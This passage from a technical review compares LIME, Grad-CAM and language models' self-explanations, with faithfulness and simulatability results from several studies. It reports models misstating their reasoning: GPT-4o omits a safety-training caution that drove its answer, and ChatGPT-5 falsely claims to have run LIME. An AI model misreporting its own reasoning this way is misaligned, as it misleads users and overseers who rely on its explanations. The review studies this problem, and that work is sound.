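The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and a result of zero means the change had no effect. For the nurses, the result is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them.

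Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them as reasons. A score near 1 means the model cites influential concepts more often than unimportant ones. The table shows GPT-4o's results for a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and GPT-4o is asked which of them is incompetent.

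| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

The plain correlation is −0.5, but Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses information from the other questions. The 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a score for one question is very uncertain.

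GPT-4o almost always answered that nobody could tell who was incompetent because the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered a caution that GPT-4o learned in safety training, which it left out of its explanations.

Over 30 questions of each kind, the scores were as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

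| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the models' order is uncertain. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer. GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety training.

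One medical question concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32, but none of the model's explanations mentioned it. They all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor who read these explanations would check the wrong evidence.

The correlation can be high even when explanations usually omit the model's reasons, because it doesn't depend on how often they mention those reasons overall. A model that cited its strongest reason in 2% of explanations and its weakest in 1% could score close to 1. Changing one concept at a time can also miss the influence of redundant evidence, as occlusion does. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, changing only one leaves the diagnosis the same, so an explanation that cites both will look unfaithful.

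### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should let a reader predict how the model will answer similar questions, a property called simulatability. In their test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It then predicts again after also seeing the explanation.

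The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 means they removed every error, and a negative gain means they added errors.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Except in a set of moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two records from an existing dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Five predictors judged each pair. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the table shows eight of the models.

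| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
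| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne, Kang and colleagues call highly misleading, about 5% to 15% depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The measure probably overstates the harm, because it counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it.

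The gain varied more between topics than between models. It averaged 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made prediction worse. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning that predictors made 30% more errors after reading its explanations. A model's average over all seven datasets does not show these differences.

Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in the models' answers. If a model answers yes in 80% of runs and no in the rest, even the best possible predictor will be wrong 20% of the time. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that the highest possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in either model.

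The score also depends on the predictor. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, removing 34% of the errors. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, removing 23%. Every predictor also tended to predict a different answer to the second question when the model gave the same one. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, explanations cut the rate of this error from 35% to 18%. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the predictor more likely to predict the same answer again, which almost any sensible explanation could do.

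For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did, even though the chain of thought was more than five times as long.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found gains, using yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These figures are not comparable with those of Mayne, Kang and colleagues, partly because the judges could decline to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge was only 40.5% accurate without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

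Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, whose accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified. So a gain for language-model predictors is poor evidence that people will benefit.

Results also differ on whether more capable models explain themselves better. Flip rates rose with model size in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, while the newer models scored lower in Matton and colleagues' tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that the gain rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones. Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of all 18 models, at 36.5%. These results are easier to reconcile if small models fail because they can't write a usable explanation and larger ones fail for other reasons.

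### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider would?

The models' own explanations gave a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models. Their help to a predictor therefore can't come entirely from being sensible, since another model's explanation could be sensible too.

One case shows how this advantage can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers asked about a better-educated employee who had been there longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors predicted this change when given GPT-5.2's own explanation, but none did when given Claude's.

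GPT-5.2 still had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off, though the interval was wide (4.5 to 13.2). Gemma 3, which writes no chain of thought, also had an advantage.

GPT-5.2's general associations with length of service could produce this advantage without any introspection. To test this, one could ask the model in a separate session, before it sees any employee, what makes people leave their jobs. If that general answer helped predictors as much as the explanation did, we would not need to assume that the model had any access to the computation behind the particular prediction. The introspection experiments by Binder and colleagues and by Lindsey give more direct evidence on whether models have such access.

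The advantage was also uneven, at 4.6 points for breast cancer and 0.9 for moral dilemmas. Including the smaller models reduced the Gemma family's advantage from 1.7 to 0.8 points.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They criticized tests that change the input and compare the answers. These tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently.

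Herrewijnen and colleagues give a reason why each assumption fails for language models. The same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited word mattered. A model may also fall back on general knowledge when words are missing, so it may still call a review negative after researchers delete every word of criticism.

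Better experiments can address much of this. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers per question, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated how much error randomness causes. Researchers can account for sensitivity to wording by repeating a test with several prompts. Qwen 3 32B's gains varied between 26% and 30% across three versions of the prompt, a fairly narrow range. Researchers can also make harmless edits to see how often the answer changes when it shouldn't.

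The objection about missing words is strongest against tests that delete text. It is weaker against the simulatability test, which mostly uses complete, realistic records and can change two features at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They also concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. If a model's explanation cites certain words but its answer stays the same without them, the explanation was at least incomplete.

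The simulatability test can't show that an explanation describes the model's internal process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of carrying the 1, for example, would score well because it would still help predict the model's answers. This may not matter to a user who wants to know how the model will treat the next patient, but it matters more to someone checking for hidden motives. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

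## Comparing the methods on the same model

Researchers can use LIME, which works with any model, to explain a language model's answer, and also ask the model for its own explanation. They can then score both explanations with the same tests. If the model also takes images, they can include Grad-CAM in the comparison.

### Running LIME on a language model

To run LIME on a language model, a researcher first decides which parts of the prompt to mask. Single words suit a short review. For a prompt that contains whole articles, sentences are more practical, because there are fewer of them and deleting one usually leaves readable text. Deletion can still change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then where "he" likes to travel. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted,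 "he" refers to John.

LIME also needs a number for the output. If the researcher can see the model's token probabilities, the number can be the probability of the original answer. The software gives the model an altered prompt followed by that answer, then multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. If the company that runs the model doesn't disclose these probabilities, the researcher can ask the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 next to its label. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues did this with ChatGPT in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). ChatGPT mostly wrote round numbers, which can hide small changes.

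The instructions in the prompt must stay the same in every run. Huang and colleagues point out that a language model with different instructions is effectively a different model. If the original prompt asked for a label and a score for every word, each altered review must be sent with that same request, even though LIME does not use the word scores in the replies. With a shorter prompt, LIME would explain the model's answer to a different request.

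The number of runs is the main obstacle. Huang and colleagues used ten altered copies per token, an average of 183 per sentence, instead of the software's default of 5,000. Each explanation took about 20 minutes, and at that speed the default would take about nine hours.

### ContextCite and its successors

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is a descendant of LIME for models that answer questions about a supplied text. It looks for the sentences that led the model to produce a particular statement:

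1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Make 32 altered versions, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, compute the probability *p* of the original statement and convert it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is called the logit.
4. Use the lasso to fit a linear surrogate that predicts the logits from the masks. Its coefficients are the sentences' scores.

A linear surrogate is more realistic when it is fitted to the logit instead of the probability. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.99 when the text contains two supporting sentences, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.45 with neither. Deleting one sentence lowers the probability by 0.09 and then deleting the other lowers it by 0.45, so no fixed weight per sentence fits both steps. The corresponding logits are 4.6, 2.2 and −0.2, so each deletion lowers the logit by the same amount, 2.4.

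ContextCite has no kernel, so it weights all versions equally. Apart from the lasso's shrinkage, a sentence's score is therefore the average logit with the sentence minus the average without it, as in LIME with an infinite kernel width. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the KernelSHAP weighting, which was worse at finding the influential sentences.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 versions of a 98-sentence text. So few were enough because a statement usually depends on few sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to *k* × log(*d*), so a text ten times as long would need only about 1.5 times as many. Individual words are harder, because more of them matter and they depend on each other more. The surrogate's predictions were less accurate when the researchers masked words.

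The ContextCite paper tests the method on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Using 32 versions of each text, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention scores were nearly as good for Llama but poor for Phi. In another test, ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction planted in the text as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

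A language model can also write its own citations as a kind of self-explanation. These usually point to sentences that support a statement, whereas ContextCite looks for sentences that caused it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, nothing in the text supports the statement, but ContextCite can still find the misread sentence. ContextCite can also give a supporting sentence a score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training.

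ContextCite shares LIME's difficulty with redundancy. If five sentences contain the same fact, the statement may become unlikely only when all five are missing, which happens in one version of the context out of 32 on average. Each sentence then gets about a sixteenth of their joint effect. In about 36% of cases, none of the 32 random versions will lack all five, and all five sentences will score close to zero. ContextCite can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, so deleting the source sentence may barely change the second statement's probability.

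Running the model 32 times for every response still takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs less. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights for how much one token draws on another. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by deleting parts of the text in a set of training examples. For a new response, it only has to combine the attention weights the model has already computed. It performed about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every response. It can also estimate which parts of a chain of thought influenced the final answer, but it needs access to the model's internal values.

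*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to long conversations between a user and an AI agent. It blocks the model's attention to the masked passages instead of deleting them, so the rest of the conversation stays in place. Each use takes 64 runs over the conversation, while attention-based methods take one.

None of these methods limits how wrong a score can be. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove such a limit for the occlusion of single tokens. Their algorithm estimates the values for all tokens with an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations proportional to

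√(log(1/ε)) / ε

The length of the prompt doesn't appear in the formula. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds with 99% probability and only for "stable" models, roughly those in which interactions among many tokens are weak. The paper's measurements on the small model Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this condition. The algorithm needs the model's gradients. Its results are occlusion values, so redundant passages still get scores near zero.

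### ChatGPT and LIME on 100 film reviews

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared LIME, occlusion and self-explanations on the same model. They took 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews, and had ChatGPT label each sentence positive or negative and give every word a score between −1 and 1. One prompt asked for the label first, and another for the word scores first. The researchers treated the two prompts as separate models and ran LIME and occlusion on each.

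Their main measures were comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when the words an explanation ranks highest are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words remain. If an output of 0.9 drops to 0.5 without the top words and to 0.8 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

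| Order | Method | Comprehen­siveness | Sufficiency | Label flips without top word | Share of words removed before label flips | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Answer first | Self-explanation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Explanation first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
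| Explanation first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Explanation first | Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |

Lower is better for sufficiency and the share of words removed, and higher is better in the other columns. When the model gave its answer before its explanation, LIME and the self-explanations tied on comprehensiveness and were close on sufficiency. Huang and colleagues concluded that a self-explanation could be a substitute for LIME that takes little computation. But the methods differed greatly in which words they marked as important, so a user who switched from one to the other would often read a different explanation.

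The rank correlations show how little these tests could distinguish. These correlations compare an explanation's ranking of words with the effect of deleting each word alone. Occlusion ranks words by exactly that effect, so it should score close to 1, but it scored 0.00 and −0.02 because ChatGPT's written confidence often did not change. It stayed the same for 82.6% of single-word deletions in the explanation-first setting and 54.5% in the answer-first setting, and the researchers broke the resulting ties at random.

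ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.9 for a review that began "One of the greatest". Removing the last word, "ever", left the confidence at 0.9, and removing "greatest" as well lowered it only to 0.8. It was still 0.8 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. The other measures rely on the same confidences, so similar scores may mean only that the tests were too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones. A gap of 0.02 on 100 sentences is also too small to support a ranking.

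Self-explanations compared less well with LIME when Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list only the few most important words, which is closer to how it explains itself in conversation. When ChatGPT answered before explaining, removing the words it listed lowered its confidence by 0.11 on average, while removing the same number of words chosen by LIME lowered it by 0.18. When it explained first, the falls were 0.10 and 0.17. On sufficiency, ChatGPT's lists did better than LIME's by only 0.01 in both orders.

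ChatGPT's word scores look more like imitation than measurement. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.7 different scores per sentence when it explained before answering and 5.7 when it answered first. When the researchers supplied examples with more precise scores, ChatGPT copied some of them. For instance, "great" had a score of 0.825 in one example, and ChatGPT gave it the same score in a new review.

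Asking for explanations also lowered accuracy. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it answered before explaining and 85% when it explained first. With the short word lists, accuracy was 83% and 80%. Each percentage point is one sentence, so the fall from 92% to 88% could be chance, although all four prompts that asked for explanations did worse. Even when the answer came first, the longer instructions could have affected it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a study in which adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt could lower performance.

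### Tests on newer models

The closest comparison on recent models favours the LIME-style methods. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. The models had to decide whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same item. They also scored each field or word and proposed an edit that would reverse their answer. The researchers compared these explanations with LEMON, which uses a LIME-style surrogate, and with two other methods that alter the records. (This LEMON is not the LIME variant that samples from a ball.)

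Teofili and colleagues scored the explanations by removing the highest-ranked features step by step and plotting the model's F1 score, which accounts for both false and missed matches. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the F1 score fell faster. The self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32 for whole fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for words, while the other methods scored below 0.1 on average for both. At the field level, the models' own edits reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the other methods.

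These gaps are much clearer than those in the ChatGPT experiment, but the tests favour methods that work by altering the input. CERTA, for example, tries edits until the answer changes, so its perfect score for edits is close to automatic, while a self-explanation involves no such search. The comparison still shows that a user who needs an edit that changes the answer is better off searching for one than relying on a self-explanation.

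Self-explanations also varied with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used a plain prompt, one with ten worked examples, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They compared the resulting feature rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. They set the temperature to zero, which largely removes random variation, so most of these differences came from the prompts.

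They then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formula for the exponential kernel. But it had produced the scores in a single response, without running itself on any altered records, and in some replies it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb resembling LIME and said it had not run the full algorithm. Llama named different methods for different records.

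Self-explanations can still make a LIME-style method more efficient. Ellmer, a hybrid that Teofili and colleagues propose, alters only the features that appear most often in the model's self-explanations across the three prompts. It was almost as faithful as the full methods and used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens. The self-explanations must therefore have included most of the important features, even if they ranked them badly. If all three explanations omit an influential feature, Ellmer is likely to miss it too.

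Two other comparisons provide less direct evidence. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares language models' rankings of sentences with Shapley-based attributions from other pretrained models, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the methods. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the comparison within each model, using financial data, but its three small open models were poor at the tasks. The weakest averaged 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so its near-random answers left little to explain.

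### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the explanation

Researchers can also apply attribution methods to the self-explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) argue that many faithfulness tests check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. According to Sun, they instead calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two sets of attributions.

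Suppose "boring" accounts for 80% of the influence on the answer "negative", "visually" for 5% and "ok" for 15%, while their shares of the influence on the explanation are 20%, 10% and 70%. The cosine similarity between the two sets of shares is 0.45, where 1 means identical proportions. The model apparently relied mainly on "boring" for its answer and on "ok" for its explanation.

Researchers can use this measure even when a written explanation makes no claim that they can check by editing the input. But the measure ignores what the explanation states. A model could rely heavily on "boring" both to choose its answer and to write that the word had no effect on that answer, and the two lists would still match. A low score is not conclusive either, because an explanation may need to mention words that played little part in the answer.

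Parcalabescu and Frank's method, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values and requires so many runs that it has been applied to only about 100 examples. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces the Shapley values with LIME and extends the comparison to tens of thousands of examples. LIME is faster but less precise, so sampling noise can make the two lists look less alike than they are.

### Training self-explanations on attribution data

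Besides revealing poor explanations, attributions can serve as training data for better ones. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried this with two versions of Tulu 2, an open model built on Llama 2. For each text, they used occlusion, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder, to find the word that contributed most to the model's own answer. They then trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one.

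They also trained separate models to black out the word or to replace it with one that would change the answer. They trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training to preserve its other abilities. An explanation counted as faithful if making the stated change reversed the model's answer. The table shows the share of faithful explanations for the larger, 13-billion-parameter model before and after training.

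| Task | Name the word | Black it out | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Topic of news articles | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training on the correct task labels instead did not have this effect, so the gains came from the explanations and not just from additional training. The words that occlusion selected reversed the answer for only 30.4% of the tweets in a sample of the training data, so the trained model's score of 25.5% was not far below what a one-word explanation could achieve.

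Explanations of several words also improved. The larger model's score rose from 23.4% to 43.5% on explanations that could list any number of words for a tweet. Models trained on one kind of explanation also improved on the other two kinds, which suggests that they learned more than a fixed format.

However, the training and the test both depend on removing or changing words. The model learns to output the values occlusion would produce, including low values for redundant words.

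Sun describes two other ways of using attributions to guide written explanations. G-TEx encodes the influential words as a graph and trains a model to write explanations with it. CLUE doesn't change the model's weights, but steers it towards pairs of phrases that agree or conflict, so that it can explain why it is uncertain about a factual claim. Both made explanations more faithful in Sun's tests, and human judges generally rated them at least as helpful.

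### Heat maps beside stated reasons

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can describe its reasons while Grad-CAM shows which image regions supported its answer. Published comparisons of the two seem scarce. The study of CLIP by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues comes close to one, but CLIP doesn't write explanations.

For an image of a dog behind a flower pot and the text "a dog", Grad-CAM's map mostly covered the dog's snout, paws and face. When the researchers changed the text to "a dog behind a pot", the map spread over the dog, the pot and the background. They took this as a sign that CLIP handles spatial relations badly. But "behind" doesn't correspond to a particular region of the image, so even a model that handled the relation well might produce a map over both objects.

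Researchers could also compare attributions for an answer and its explanation on images. Grad-CAM can start from the log-probability of a whole caption, so it could make one map for the answer and another for the explanation. Suppose a model labels a picture "nurse" and writes that it relied on the uniform. If the map for "nurse" covers the face and the map for the explanation covers the clothes, the stated reason is doubtful. To check, a researcher could cover the face and the uniform in turn, running the model again each time. LIME could provide a further check by masking superpixels and recording the probability of "nurse".

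A mismatch between the map and the stated reason would not by itself show which is wrong. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues note that vision transformers often use background patches to collect information from the rest of the picture. A map could therefore highlight an empty wall even though the model had used the uniform.

### A shared idea: predicting nearby outputs

LIME and the simulatability test both measure an explanation by how well it predicts the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Mayne and colleagues draw this parallel, treating a self-explanation as a kind of interpretable model, written in words, of the language model that produced it.

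The two scores even have the same form. LIME's R² and the normalised simulatability gain can both be written as

1 − (prediction error with the explanation / prediction error without it)

The baseline without an explanation is the average output for LIME and a predictor that sees only the model's original answer for the simulatability test. LIME measures squared differences between numbers, and the simulatability test counts wrong predictions.

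The numbers are not directly comparable, because the inputs and the predictors differ. LIME fits its surrogate to the same altered copies on which it calculates R², while a language model writes its explanation without seeing the questions used to test it. A surrogate's prediction is also simple arithmetic, whereas a reader has to interpret a self-explanation. Researchers could put both on one scale by giving the same predictors LIME's coefficients for some questions and the self-explanation for others.

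Both scores also depend on which inputs count as similar. Mayne and colleagues pair similar questions because less similar ones can test something other than the explanation. They cite a model that judged a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking next whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the predictor could guess the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

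### The three methods side by side

The entries below describe the standard versions of each method.

| | LIME | Grad-CAM | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which parts of the input raise or lower the output when they are present? | Which regions of the image support this output? | What reasons does the model state for its answer? |
| Access needed | A number for each altered input | Feature maps and gradients | The model's text |
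| Cost | By default, 5,000 runs for a text and 1,000 for an image; ContextCite uses 32 | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | The extra text |
| Repeatability | Varies with the random seed, less so with more copies | Same map each time for a fixed network, layer and output | Varies with random sampling and the wording of the request |
| What it can express | A weight for each part chosen in advance | Location and relative strength | Anything words can describe, including rules and missing information |
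| Guarantee | Coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows, but these need not reflect the model's mechanism | Before negative values are dropped, the map divides the score correctly among positions if the network ends in global average pooling | None |
| Typical fault | Relies on unrealistic copies and misses interactions between parts | Highlights regions the network did not use, or is too coarse | Gives plausible reasons and omits what determined the answer |
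| Can training bias the report? | Ordinary training does not reward particular coefficients, but a developer can build a model that misleads LIME | Ordinary training does not reward particular maps | Yes, because training directly shapes what the model writes |

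## What people do with the explanations

The simulated users in the early tests of LIME followed fixed rules. People interpret explanations using their own knowledge and expectations, so only experiments with people can show whether the explanations help them.

### Wolves, huskies and newsgroup posts

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

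The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the other two misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

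| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Of the 15 students who had not mentioned snow at first, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. The change is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues describe no control group. Students might have become more suspicious just from seeing the pictures and hearing the questions again. Both mistakes were also clues to the role of snow, and 12 students had thought of it without LIME.

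Two further experiments used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning had to choose between a classifier trained on the original posts and one trained after Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many of the misleading words. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

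Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers for six posts, with six words per explanation, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or the greedy method, and the posts were either selected by SP-LIME or chosen at random. Each of the four combinations had 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four, and best with LIME and SP-LIME's selection. No group saw the posts without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the serious problems in the data. This suggests that the raw posts would not have been enough.

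In the other experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each looked at ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The first ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of those, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Each round took a worker about 3.6 minutes. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Workers removed 200 words on average with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection. They largely agreed on the 200 words, with at least half of the workers picking 174 of them and all of the workers picking 68.

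This is good evidence that people without training can use LIME's output to improve a model. It is less clear how much of the improvement required LIME, because the experiment had no comparison group that crossed out words on a plain list of the most common ones. Such a group might have achieved some of the same gain, since people can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

### Can viewers read a Grad-CAM map?

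Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether viewers can tell which category a map is for. They took photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 crowd workers which category it showed. They used 90 pairs of photograph and category, with four kinds of map for each pair, and collected nine ratings per map. Workers named the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

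The higher figure is for the version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail, and the experiment did not include the plain heat map. The score is also modest, since guessing would have given 50% if workers had to name one of the two objects. The test measures only whether people can read the map, not whether the map is faithful to the network.

In a second experiment, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 had a mean average precision (a measure of classification quality) of 79.09 on the test collection, and AlexNet had 69.20. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, so only the explanations differed. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. Their ratings averaged 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

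Workers could therefore pick out the better network from its maps, but they could do so from guided backpropagation too, and Guided Grad-CAM added only 0.27 points. The experiment also compared only one pair of networks. If the better network had neater maps, workers who preferred neat maps would have given the same ratings. A stricter test would include a pair in which the worse network has the neater maps.

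None of these studies tested whether an explanation reveals a fault that nobody suspects. The husky pictures contained the snow, and two of them showed the classifier failing because of it. The newsgroup workers saw words that were plainly out of place and knew their task was to find bad ones. In practice, a developer may receive a model with no hint that anything is wrong and no example of the failure.

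### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. Researchers have tested this with language models as the readers, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used people. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and screened out those who did not understand the task. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

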